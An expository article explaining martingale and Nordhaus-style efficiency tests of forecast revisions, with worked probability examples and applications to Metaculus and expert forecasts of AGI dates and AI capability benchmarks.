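# Martingale tests of forecast revisions, applied to forecasts of AI timelines and capabilities

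## Why a good forecaster's next revision should be unpredictable

A martingale test of forecast revisions is a statistical check on whether the changes to a forecast are predictable. Probability theory implies that if a forecaster has used all the available information, nobody with the same information can predict the average direction of the next change. Economists developed such tests for forecasts of things like economic growth. The tests are appealing for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) because they need only the revisions. Ordinary scoring compares forecasts with what happened, and many of the AI events being forecast are years away.

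People argue most about forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the general abilities of a human mind, though each forecast defines it a little differently. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, when a modest version would arrive, meaning a single system that can handle language tests and also play a video game. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* later reported that the forecasters' combined date was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the date they gave in early 2020.

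To some readers this looked like proof of bad reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, was the bluntest. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) quotes him on watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had taken six years before. Yudkowsky also wondered whether the Metaculus crowd would do better to forecast what its own forecast would be in three years. Jotto999 replied that Yudkowsky had posted no scoreable forecasts himself, so nobody could check whether he was ahead. That complaint about Yudkowsky's record is fair, but it leaves open whether predictable revisions are a sign of irrationality.

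Forecast errors have also tended to go in one direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress, and that superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated it by more. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. Those who overestimated the pace were mostly heads of AI companies, and they were only slightly off.

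### Beliefs and information

A probability here is a degree of belief. Someone who puts 25% on rain tomorrow thinks it as likely as drawing a heart from a shuffled pack. An expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so a ticket that pays $100 only if it rains has an expected value of $25 to this person. A median is the value that the true figure is equally likely to be above or below. A forecaster's median date for an event such as AGI is the date by which they think it is as likely as not to have happened.

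A forecast revision is the change between two successive forecasts of the same event or quantity. The forecaster's information set is everything they knew, or could have known, when they made the forecast.

The words "could have known" carry a lot of weight, and the quarrel over Metaculus shows why. What had set it off in May 2022 was Gato, a system from the company DeepMind that could both handle text and play games. In the replies to Jotto999, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the crowd should have moved earlier, because Gato merely put together components that researchers had already published. David Johnston, who was forecasting on the question, remembered it differently. He had doubted that anyone would bother to combine words and games in one system, since the combination might never become an exciting thing to work on. Gato removed that doubt, and he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. (The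 crowd had been at 2042 when he was at 2034.)

If Kokotajlo is right, the forecaster already had the relevant facts and revised late, whereas if Johnston is right, the decisive fact was new. We can't tell from the dates alone which of them is right.

### Today's probability is the average of tomorrow's

Two coins are enough to show the central result. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, imagine someone who watches two fair coins land one after the other and holds a belief about the event "two heads". Before the first toss the probability is 25%. If the first coin lands heads, it rises to 50%, because everything now depends on the second coin. If the first coin lands tails, it drops to 0%. The two cases are equally likely, so the average of the possible new probabilities is

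½ × 50% + ½ × 0% = 25%,

which is where the observer started. The forecast is certain to move by 25 points, and the expected revision is zero.

Nothing here depends on coins. Let H be any event and E any piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. H can come about together with E or without it, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E).

The probability of two things together is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Hence

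P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

P(H | E) is the probability the forecaster will assign to H given that they see E, and P(H | not E) is the probability they will assign to H if E fails to appear. The left side is today's forecast, and the right side is the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts. Yudkowsky (2007) named this relation in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. A reference entry of the same title on LessWrong, the forum associated with his writing, treats the name as a synonym for the law of iterated expectations.

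Mathematicians usually state that law for any uncertain quantity X. Write I(t) for the information set today and I(t+1) for the one tomorrow, which contains everything in I(t) and perhaps more. Then

E[ E[X | I(t+1)] | I(t) ] = E[X | I(t)].

In words, today's expected value of X equals the average of the expected values one might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each seems today. If X is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, its expected value is the event's probability, so the coin result is a special case. The law holds for probabilities and expected values, but it need not hold for medians, including the median AGI dates that Metaculus publishes.

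If a forecaster expects their next revision to be upward or downward on average, they should make that revision now. Suppose they say 25% today but expect to say 30% tomorrow, averaged over everything they might learn by then. They already have whatever grounds there are for the extra five points, so they should say 30% today.

The law also ties the size of a possible revision to its likelihood. For example, a forecaster might put 80% on AGI before 2040, under some fixed definition, and be 90% sure that the next generation of AI models will improve as much as the last one did. If seeing that improvement would raise the forecast to 82%, not seeing it must lower the forecast to 62%, since 0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 62 = 80. The fall is nine times as large as the rise because it is one-ninth as likely. A forecaster therefore can't consistently say that good news is nearly certain and would raise the forecast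 a lot, but that its absence would hardly matter.

An outsider who wants to use this as a test has a problem, because the averages above use the forecaster's own probabilities for the evidence, while the outsider sees only what happened. Suppose the two coins are weighted so that each lands heads nine times in ten, but the observer thinks they are fair. The observer's forecast still starts at 25% and moves to 50% or 0% after the first toss. But it now moves to 50% nine times in ten, so its average after the toss is 45%. Anyone who knew about the weights could have predicted an average rise of 20 points.

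The observer had a wrong model of the coins but followed the rules of probability. Whether the wrong model counts against them depends on whether they could have found out about the weights, which is the same issue Kokotajlo and Johnston argued about. A martingale test therefore checks both the forecaster's consistency and the soundness of their initial beliefs.

### The average change and the likely direction

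A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is the textbook case. With p(t) for the probability a forecaster holds at time t, the definition reads

E[ p(t+1) | I(t) ] = p(t),

and the law of iterated expectations guarantees it for anyone who updates correctly from sound starting beliefs.

This condition restricts the average of the next change but not its most likely direction. If the observer in the two-coin example sees both fair coins at once, the probability of two heads has a ¼ chance of rising from 25% to 100% and a ¾ chance of falling to 0%. A fall is three times as likely as a rise, yet the average change is ¼ × 75 − ¾ × 25 = 0 percentage points. Someone who guesses "down" will usually be right, but that doesn't mean the forecast is flawed.

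A rational forecaster's confidence should stay the same on average from one revision to the next, as Yudkowsky explained in a 2007 essay. He also wanted a sane person's beliefs to take "a random epistemic walk". If he meant that each step should be as likely to go up as down, that is stricter than probability theory requires. Rational revisions can mostly go in one direction, and on some kinds of question they usually will.

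Still, the condition limits how often a forecast can rise sharply. Augenblick and Rabin note that a rational forecaster at 5% can reach 100% only 5% of the time. The same reasoning limits smaller climbs. If a forecaster now at probability p has a chance q of later being at k times p or higher, those cases contribute at least q × k × p to the average of the later forecasts. That average has to equal p, so q can be at most 1/k. For example, no one should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will double. A person who gave AGI by 2030 a 10% chance should have thought it at most 20% likely that they would one day say 50%. One such climb is weak evidence against a forecaster, because events with a 20% chance are common, but the same climb on many unrelated questions would be hard to excuse.

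A forecaster also cannot be certain that their probability will ever rise above its present value. *Predictability of future credence changes* (Pruss, 2023) gives a short proof for anyone who updates in separate steps. Suppose the probability were certain to exceed its present value, r, at some point, and consider the first time it does. Doob's optional sampling theorem, a result about martingales, implies that the expected value of the probability at that moment is r. But every possible value at that moment is above r, so their average cannot be r.

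The proof fails for someone who updates continuously, as Pruss shows with an example from the philosopher Alan Hájek. A cable repairman will come after 8:00 and no later than 16:00, and he is equally likely to come in the morning or the afternoon. However early he arrives, there is a moment after 8:00 when he has not yet come. At that moment, part of the morning has been ruled out but none of the afternoon, so the customer's probability of an afternoon visit has risen above one half, and the customer could have been sure in advance that it would. This exception does not affect tests that use published forecasts, because those forecasts are a finite list of numbers.

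To test whether forecasts form a martingale, one multiplies the next revision by any quantity computed from the forecasts so far and averages the product over many cases. Augenblick and Rabin point out that for a martingale this average should be zero, whichever quantity one chooses. A natural choice is the previous revision. If upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions, the average is positive. The economist William Nordhaus built his conditions for an efficient forecast around this idea.

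### The AI forecasts open to such tests

The forecasts differ in what they predict and how they are made. Metaculus scores participants for accuracy, which gives them a reputational reason to return and revise, and combines their answers into a community prediction. According to AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the future of AI, this prediction gives different users different weights. It can therefore change because people change their minds or because different people are forecasting.

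Metaculus also has a stricter question than the "weakly general" one. Its definition, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces, requires a single system that can, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour test in which human judges ask it deliberately hard questions through text, images and audio. In late October 2025 the median date for that system was June 2033. Some time between July and October 2026 it was 8 November 2030, and the forecasters gave a 50% chance that the date would fall between March 2028 and October 2036. The median had moved about two years and seven months earlier.

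In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out according to what happens. If a contract pays $1 when an event occurs and trades at 30 cents, its price corresponds roughly to a 30% probability. Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money, and its version of the stricter AGI question gives an expected year instead of a median. AI Impacts observes that a market cannot reward a correct prediction if the predicted event prevents the payout, and that many people believe human-level AI might lead to human extinction.

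Other forecasts concern what AI systems can do by a given time. A benchmark tests different systems on the same fixed set of tasks, with the same scoring rule. ARC-AGI-2, for example, is a benchmark of visual puzzles. In the second half of 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the best score on it before 2027 was 96.5%.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) call the trend in this horizon the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. In that update, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

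Those forecasters revised their forecasts again in November, after METR estimated how much AI was already speeding up work at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took the estimate to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it had historically been. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Kokotajlo had put 50% on a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs. Now the whole group thought it likely during 2027. If the 4% figure was accurate, a surprise that large should occur in fewer than one in 25 such forecasts, but a single case cannot show whether it was accurate.

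## Nordhaus's efficiency tests

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast strongly efficient if it uses all the information available when it was made. An outsider can hardly check this, because nobody can list everything a forecaster could have known. Nordhaus therefore also defined weak efficiency, which considers only the forecaster's own past forecasts, since the forecaster must have known those. A forecast is weakly efficient if neither its error nor its later revisions are correlated with past revisions.

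The concept resembles stock market efficiency, as Nordhaus (1985) noted in a working paper of the same title. If a rise in a share's price were usually followed by another, traders would buy after the first rise until the pattern disappeared. Outside prediction markets, nobody trades against forecasters this way, so a pattern in their revisions can last for years.

### Forecasts of one fixed event

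The tests require repeated forecasts of the same outcome, such as the date of AGI under one fixed definition or the best ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027. Forecasts of the chance of AGI "within the next ten years" don't qualify, because the deadline moves with the date of the forecast. If someone says 40% in 2025 and 45% in 2026, the first forecast is for AGI by 2035 and the second is for AGI by 2036, so the increase may reflect news or only the extra year. Economists call such a series a rolling forecast, and when Nordhaus wrote, most studies of forecasting used them.

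Rolling forecasts cause a further problem, described in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts* (Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates, 2003). If a monthly survey collects forecasts of inflation over the coming twelve months, each forecast period shares eleven months with the next. An unexpected jump in oil prices therefore pushes the errors of many consecutive forecasts in the same direction, so the errors are correlated even if every forecaster was efficient.

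With a fixed event, the error and the revisions have a simple relation. Let X be the quantity, which becomes known at time T, and let F(t) be the forecast of it at time t. The revision is r(t) = F(t) − F(t−1), and the error still to come is e(t) = X − F(t). Once X is known the forecast equals X, so the error must be the sum of all the revisions that remain:

e(t) = r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T).

A forecaster who expects AGI in 2050 and sees it arrive in 2042 will have revised by −8 years in total, whatever the path.

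Nordhaus proved that an efficient forecast's error is uncorrelated with past revisions and that each revision is uncorrelated with earlier ones. Bakhshi and colleagues derive the second result from the first by working backwards from the end. At time T−1 only one revision remains, so it equals the error and is uncorrelated with past revisions. At T−2 the error is the sum of the last two revisions. Past revisions are uncorrelated with both this sum and the last revision, so they are also uncorrelated with the second-to-last revision. Repeating this step proves the result for all earlier revisions.

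### The two regressions

A regression estimates how much one quantity changes, on average, when another changes by one unit. Nordhaus's propositions give two of them:

e(t) = a + b × r(t) + noise

r(t) = c + λ × r(t−1) + noise

For an efficient forecaster, a, b, c and λ are all zero. If λ is 0.4, a one-year revision in either direction is followed, on average, by a further revision of 0.4 years in the same direction. If λ is −0.4, the forecaster tends to take back 0.4 years of the original revision. If b is 0.4 and the forecaster moves a date one year earlier, the event still tends to arrive 0.4 years before the new date. Positive slopes suggest that the forecaster revises too little, and negative slopes suggest that the forecaster revises too much.

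Only the regression of errors on revisions requires a known outcome, so it cannot yet be used on forecasts of AGI dates. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, prefer the regression of revisions on revisions because governments keep revising their figures for economic growth, and calculating errors would require choosing which version to treat as the truth. The same advantage applies to AGI forecasts, since people disagree about whether a given AI system is "general".

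The constant c matters as much as the slope λ when all the revisions go in one direction. Suppose someone's forecast date for AGI moves by −3, −1, −3 and −1 years. Every revision makes the date earlier, but λ is −1 because large and small revisions alternate. The steady drift appears in c, which is −4. So a long run of revisions in one direction doesn't imply a positive λ, and a test of the slope alone can miss the drift.

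A constant away from zero is hard to interpret when there is only one event. Bakhshi and colleagues point out that one shock just before the outcome can leave every earlier forecast wrong in the same direction, through no fault of the forecasters. In their data, fund managers predicted British inflation for seven Decembers, with about 23 monthly forecasts for each. The average forecast was persistently too high for six of them, yet the paper's most careful tests of the revisions found no significant inefficiency. Economists usually pool several events for this reason, but the arrival of AGI is a single event. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) examines the practice of pooling.

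### Fifty of fifty-one

Nordhaus ran the tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, successive revisions were positively correlated. If the forecasts had been efficient, roughly half of the correlations should have been negative. The tests were probably not independent, since the same recession or oil shock can affect many forecasts, but the result is still very lopsided.

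Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, had earlier examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982, covering forecasts by four major forecasters and the consensus forecast (the mean or median of many people's forecasts). They found that the forecasters were slow to incorporate news. They thought the forecasters might have avoided large, rapid changes because these would make them look inconsistent. They also saw possible signs of herding towards the consensus.

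Forecasters who dislike appearing inconsistent may spread a large revision over several smaller ones. A bank's economist who cuts a growth forecast from 3% to 1% in one month has to explain to clients what was wrong with last month's 3%. Cutting it by half a point four times is less embarrassing, even if the economist believed in 1% all along. The published forecast then changes more slowly than the economist's belief, and the regressions can't be used to distinguish this from a belief that changes slowly.

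A simpler explanation may be that people are slow to believe news. An, Jalles and Loungani found that forecasters revise slowly in ordinary years and faster in recessions, but still not fast enough to avoid large errors. Forecasters also underestimate strong booms. This fits Nordhaus's view that they are reluctant to absorb either good or bad news, and counts against the idea that they are merely optimistic.

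Later studies mostly agree with Nordhaus about consensus forecasts of growth. *How quickly do forecasters incorporate news?* (Isiklar, Lahiri and Loungani, 2006) rejected efficiency in all 18 countries it examined. One cause was that forecasters neglected foreign news. Forecasts for Canada, for example, would have improved if forecasters had paid more attention to the United States. Identifying the neglected news is more useful than showing only that forecasters update slowly.

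### Moving part of the way

The simplest model of sluggish updating is partial adjustment. Let F*(t) be the efficient forecast at time t, and suppose that the forecaster moves only a fraction k of the way to it each period:

F(t) = F(t−1) + k × [F*(t) − F(t−1)].

Writing the same equation for the period before and subtracting it gives

r(t) = (1 − k) × r(t−1) + k × n(t),

where n(t) = F*(t) − F*(t−1) is the revision that an efficient forecaster would have made. Call it the news. Nobody can predict the news from past revisions, so the slope λ is simply 1 − k. A forecaster who goes the whole way has k = 1 and λ = 0.

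Suppose a forecaster's expected date for AGI (the mean, not the median) is 2050, and then news arrives that justifies moving it to 2042. With k = 0.5, the forecaster moves to 2046, then 2044, then 2043, so the eight-year change is spread over revisions of −4, −2, −1, −0.5 and so on. Anyone who knew k could have doubled the first revision to get 2042 immediately.

Smaller values of k make the delay much longer. With k = 0.2, the first four revisions are about −1.6, −1.3, −1.0 and −0.8, so after four rounds the forecaster has covered less than five of the eight years. The length of a round depends on the forecaster, and k = 0.5 is a far milder fault when rounds are monthly than when they are yearly.

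Real forecasters keep receiving news. Suppose that after the first move, to 2046, new evidence makes the efficient date later, shifting it from 2042 to 2044. The forecaster now moves halfway from 2046 to 2044 and announces 2045. The new evidence made AGI look further away than before, yet the forecaster moved the date a year earlier. A sluggish forecaster's revision can therefore have the opposite sign from the latest news, so it is risky to infer the direction of that month's news from the revision.

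Partial adjustment also determines the slope in the regression of errors on revisions. A revision of r(t) closes a fraction k of the gap, so the part that remains is (1 − k)/k times as large as the revision. At k = 0.5 this ratio is 1, so a forecaster who has moved four years still has four more to move.

A sluggish forecaster's revisions are also too small relative to the errors they correct. Bakhshi and colleagues show that if revisions are uncorrelated, the variance of the error equals the sum of the variances of all later revisions. In the example, an efficient forecaster makes one revision of −8, whose square is 64. The sluggish forecaster's revisions of −4, −2, −1 and so on also total −8, but their squares add up to only about 21.

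### Why a crowd can fail when its members pass

Yudkowsky's complaint was about a crowd, the Metaculus forecasters, and a positive λ means less for a crowd than for a person. Suppose everyone expects AGI in 2050 and the true date will be 2042. Each person forms their own reading of the evidence. The readings are right on average but noisy, and each is only as reliable as the belief that person started with, so the rational response is to move halfway toward it. Someone whose reading is 2038 moves to 2044, and someone whose reading is 2046 moves to 2048. Because the readings average 2042, the forecasts average 2046.

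The next year each person gets a new reading, just as noisy as the last. Their forecast should now be the average of their starting belief and the two readings, since all three are equally reliable. The mean forecast moves to about 2044.7, then to 2044 a year later, and then to 2043.6. It moves in the same direction for years although nobody is underreacting to new evidence.

A little algebra confirms that each member passes Nordhaus's test. Measure everything as a difference from the starting date, and let the true difference X vary from question to question with variance v. A person's readings are s₁ = X + u₁ and s₂ = X + u₂, where the errors u₁ and u₂ are independent and also have variance v. That person's revisions are

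r₁ = s₁/2 and r₂ = (s₂ − s₁/2)/3.

The covariance of s₁ and s₂ is v and the variance of s₁ is 2v, so the covariance of r₁ and r₂ is (v − v)/6 = 0. In the mean forecast of a large crowd, the errors cancel out, so the revisions are X/2 and X/6. The second is always a third of the first, so λ is 1/3.

The difference comes from information. A single person can't tell how much of their reading is error, so the best they can do is move halfway toward it. These errors almost cancel out in the crowd's average. Someone who saw the average move from 2050 to 2046, and knew that everybody had gone halfway, could work out that the answer was 2042. If the average is public, members who ignore it are neglecting available information. Metaculus publishes its combined date, so its forecasters have less excuse for stopping halfway than people who never see each other's answers.

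A crowd's mean forecast can also move gradually because its members revise at different times. Suppose a randomly chosen half of them revise each quarter, and each member moves straight from 2050 to 2042 the first time they revise. Over three quarters the mean moves to 2046, 2044 and 2043, as it would for one sluggish forecaster with k = 0.5.

Dovern and colleagues could check this explanation because their data include individual forecasters' predictions of economic growth, 188,639 in all, from 36 countries. When they ignored how far away the target year was, the slope λ for the consensus was about 0.5 over three-month periods. If infrequent revising were the only cause, about half of the forecasters would have revised in a typical quarter, but 80% to 90% did. These forecasters were mostly banks and research institutes answering a monthly survey, though. Volunteers on Metaculus answer when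 they like, so old forecasts could matter more there.

Dovern and colleagues estimated λ at 0.40 for the consensus and 0.20 for individuals, after allowing for the distance to the target year. Averaging the forecasts roughly doubled the apparent sluggishness but didn't create all of it, because individuals' own revisions were still positively correlated.

### Individuals who overreact

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, regressed errors on revisions to measure how slowly a consensus absorbs news. For American inflation the slope was 1.2, meaning that when the consensus rose by one point, inflation came in 1.2 points above the new forecast on average. The slope averaged about 0.7 across 13 economic variables. Under partial adjustment, this corresponds to a k of 0.59 and a λ of 0.41, almost exactly what Dovern and colleagues found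 from revisions alone.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko attributed the slopes to noisy or delayed information and assumed that each forecaster was rational, in which case the slope for individuals should be zero. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues tested this in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), using 22 series of forecasts from two surveys of professional forecasters in the United States. The slope was positive for the consensus in 17 of the 22 series but negative for individuals in 14. The typical forecaster overreacted, so outcomes tended to fall below forecasts that had been raised.

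Some of their slopes, all from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, show how far the two can diverge:

| Quantity forecast (United States) | Slope for the consensus | Slope for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| GDP before adjusting for inflation | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Ten-year government bond rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
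| Federal government consumption | −0.43 | −0.59 |

The individual slope for inflation is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For unemployment, individuals really do seem sluggish.

Forecasters can each move too far while their average doesn't move far enough. In the model that Bordalo and colleagues propose, forecasters give too much weight to whatever the latest news has made more likely. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that people typically react about 50% more strongly than they should. In the AGI example, where the rational response was to move halfway to a reading, forecasters who overreact by this much move three-quarters of the way to their own readings, which is too far given how noisy the readings are. Yet the average moves only from 2050 to 2044, still two years short of 2042, because nobody has reacted to anyone else's evidence.

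The same model implies that a consensus forecast becomes less sluggish as more of the information becomes public. Bordalo and colleagues suggest this is why the consensus for long-term interest rates shows little sluggishness, since everyone can watch the bond market. By that logic, a crowd should respond faster to a published benchmark score than to scattered impressions of how useful AI is at work.

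Fuhrer reads the evidence on individuals differently. *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence* studied professional forecasters in the United States and Europe, as well as American households, and concluded that individuals significantly underreact. According to Clements (2022), in *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement*, Fuhrer objects to the negative slopes because the level of a person's forecast predicts the error, while the revision doesn't. If that is right, someone with an unusually high forecast tends to be too high whether or not they have just raised it, and the slope is little evidence of how they react to news. The evidence that a consensus is usually sluggish is much stronger than the evidence for any claim about its members.

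### Noise, contests and small slopes

A forecaster who adds random noise to their forecasts will also look as if they overreact. Noise that makes this month's forecast too high makes this month's revision too large and next month's too small. When the forecasts are only independent noise around a constant, λ is −0.5. To check whether noise explained their results, Bordalo and colleagues compared errors with revisions of forecasts for a different quarter, since the same noise should not affect both. The slopes for individuals were still negative.

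Noise can also hide sluggishness, because noise lowers λ and sluggishness raises it. Franses, Chang and McAleer (2011), in *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions*, modelled a forecast as the output of a statistical model plus the forecaster's intuition, and showed that different forecasting habits can produce the same λ. The estimates they collected ranged from about 0.4, for American forecasts of the corn crop, to an average of −0.41, which Clements (1997) obtained for a British institute's growth forecasts. A λ near zero is consistent with efficiency, but it could also come from a sluggish forecaster with erratic intuitions.

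Clements (2022) notes that an inefficient forecast implies an irrational forecaster only if the forecaster wants only to be accurate. Some forecasters gain by staying close to the consensus, which makes their forecasts slow to change. In a contest where only the winner gets a prize, forecasters can gain by exaggerating their private information. Bordalo and colleagues doubt that such motives explain all of the overreaction, because they found it even in a survey that keeps its forecasters anonymous.

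Using these patterns to make better forecasts is harder than finding them. When Clements corrected individual forecasts for past inefficiency, using only what each forecaster could have known at the time, the lasting differences in accuracy between forecasters shrank considerably. This suggests that some forecasters do worse because they use their information badly. But Eva and Winkler (2023), cited in Croushore (2025), found that the predictability of forecast errors was fragile and that nobody could have used it to improve forecasts in real time. Someone who finds a positive λ in past AGI dates and extrapolates the next revision from it would be relying on the same kind of predictability.

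## Which number to test: medians, means and probabilities

Nordhaus's regressions treat each forecast as an expected value, but *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* notes that forecasters who define their AGI dates usually give medians. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland reports his own and Kokotajlo's past AGI forecasts as medians because that is the statistic with the most past data. A rational forecaster's median can drift in a predictable direction, so a test designed for means can wrongly flag that drift as an error.

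### How a rational median drifts

Suppose a forecaster puts 60% on AGI arriving in 2030 and 40% on 2070, perhaps because everything depends on whether current methods are enough. Their median date is 2030. If they then learn which date is right, that date becomes their new median, so its expected value today is

0.6 × 2030 + 0.4 × 2070 = 2046.

They should expect to move their median 16 years later on average, but they have no reason to move it now. With the weights reversed, the median is 2070 and the expected new median is 2054, so they should expect to move it 16 years earlier. De Castro and Galvao (2019) point out in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior* that the law of iterated expectations does not hold for quantiles, such as the median.

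In both cases the median ends up, on average, at the mean of the original forecast. This happens whenever the forecaster eventually learns the answer. AGI forecasts, including the one on Metaculus, tend to have a long tail of late dates, which puts the mean later than the median. The median of such a forecast should therefore move later, on average, by the time the answer is known, so this kind of drift is a poor explanation for a median that keeps moving earlier.

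Partial evidence can move the median a long way in either direction. Suppose the forecaster with 40% on 2070 is waiting for a report that will either raise that probability to 51% or rule out 2070. For the average to stay at 40%, the first result must have a probability of 0.40/0.51, or about 78%. The forecaster is therefore about 78% sure that their median will move by 40 years, even though the probability of 2070 will have risen by only 11 percentage points.

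A rational forecaster can expect their median to move only so far. Kolotilin and Wolitzky (2024), in *Distributions of Posterior Quantiles via Matching*, work out every distribution that the forecaster's next median could have, given their present beliefs. Yang and Zentefis (2024), in *Monotone Function Intervals*, prove the same result differently. It follows that the expected next median must lie between the average date in the earlier half of the forecaster's distribution and the average date in the later half. Someone who thinks every date from 2030 to 2070 is equally likely has a median of 2050, and their expected next median can be anywhere from 2040 to 2060.

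The extremes come from evidence that narrows the answer to two dates, such as 2035 and 2055, and leaves them almost equally likely. A slight difference in probability then determines which date is the median, and if the earlier date is nearly always the slightly likelier one, the average new median is close to 2040. These limits also cover evidence that arrives over many years, because one can treat everything the forecaster learns by, say, 2035 as a single piece of evidence. Anyone who knows the whole distribution can therefore test whether a median has drifted too far, but knowing the median alone is not enough.

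### Mean dates and their missing scale

The mean date avoids this problem. In the first example, it is 2046 before the truth comes out and 2046 on average afterwards. But the mean depends on distant dates that nobody can say much about. Moving 1% of the probability from 2200 to 3200 makes the mean ten years later without changing any forecast about this century.

Any chance that AGI never arrives makes the mean infinite or undefined. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* suggests that some people may have in mind the mean over only the cases where AGI arrives. That figure is finite, but it isn't a martingale. Suppose 2030, 2070 and "never" each have a probability of one third, so the conditional mean is 2050. If the forecaster then learns whether AGI will arrive in 2030, the figure becomes 2030 with probability one third and 2070 with probability two thirds, which averages to about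 2057 rather than 2050.

Even where the mean exists, we can learn little from a series of mean dates alone. Suppose someone's expected date is 2050, and each year there is a 99% chance of news that moves it one year earlier and a 1% chance of an obstacle that moves it 99 years later. The expected revision is −0.99 + 0.99 = 0, so the forecaster is rational. Yet the chance of ten one-year cuts in a row, from 2050 to 2040, is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

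Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any path of expected values, however strange, some rational process makes that path as likely as one wants, short of certainty. This is possible because an enormous but improbable jump that did not happen can balance all the revisions that did. For example, a path that bounces a hundred times between 0.01 and 0.99 would be extremely unlikely if the quantity had to end at 0 or 1, but it could be common if the quantity might end at plus or minus ten billion.

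The missing information is the scale of the forecaster's uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected sum of squared revisions equals the expected fall in the variance that the forecaster assigns to the outcome. In the example with ten cuts, each year contributes

0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 99² = 99,

so the forecaster must have started with a standard deviation of at least 31 years or so. If they had published 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years, the appeal to an unseen obstacle would fail. Pooling many events can also help, since some of the rare jumps should then turn up. But nobody can reject a single series of bare dates as irrational, however one-sided it looks.

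### Turning the date into a probability

Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, convert a forecast distribution into a threshold probability and track the probability that the outcome will fall below a fixed level. For AGI the level is a date, so "2046 on average" becomes "60% before 2050". Unlike the median date, this probability is a martingale for a rational forecaster.

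The forecaster with 60% on 2030 and 40% on 2070 has a 60% probability of AGI before 2050. Learning the truth would take this probability to 100% with a 60% chance and to 0% with a 40% chance, which averages 60%. The report that could move their median by 40 years would lower the probability only from 60% to 49%, and the other possible result would raise it to 100%. "Never" is also easy to handle, because it counts as not before 2050.

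Foster and Stine take their threshold from the first forecast. For example, if the first median date for AGI is 2040, a tester can follow the probability of AGI before 2040, which starts at 50% by definition. Fixing the date before looking at the later forecasts is important because it prevents the tester from picking whichever date makes the revisions look most suspicious.

Converting old forecasts into threshold probabilities takes some guesswork, because a median gives only one point on the probability curve. Metaculus also publishes the dates that bound the middle half of its forecast, which makes three points, but anything between them depends on the curve one draws. With surveys, one must also decide how to combine the experts' forecasts. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* fits a curve to each expert's answers but leaves open how best to merge the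 curves. Earlier analysts averaged the probabilities. If the method changed between two surveys, the threshold probability could move even if no expert had changed their mind.

Many forecasters prefer to think in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). But as a commenter on *is metaculus slow to update* shows, log-odds are not a martingale, because they are a curved function of the probability. For example, someone at 80% who is equally likely to go to 70% or 90% has log-odds of 1.39 now and 1.52 on average after the change.

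### Movement and uncertainty reduction

Threshold probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, and Augenblick and Rabin base their test on this built-in scale. They define movement as the sum of squared changes in a probability over time, and they measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement over any period equals expected uncertainty reduction, which is the fall in p(1 − p) over that period.

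The proof takes a few lines. Let the probability be p now and q after the next revision. The movement is (q − p)² and the uncertainty reduction is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first, the q² terms cancel and what remains is

movement − uncertainty reduction = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The forecaster already knows p, and the expected value of q is p, so the expected value of the right side is zero. The same is true at every later revision, so the expected value of the sum over all revisions is also zero. If the question eventually resolves, the final uncertainty is zero, so the expected total movement is p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability.

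In the example of the two fair coins, the probability of two heads starts at 25%, so the expected movement should be ¼ × ¾ = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the movement is (¼)² = 1/16. If it lands heads, the rise to 50% and the final step to 100% or 0% add up to (¼)² + (½)² = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16.

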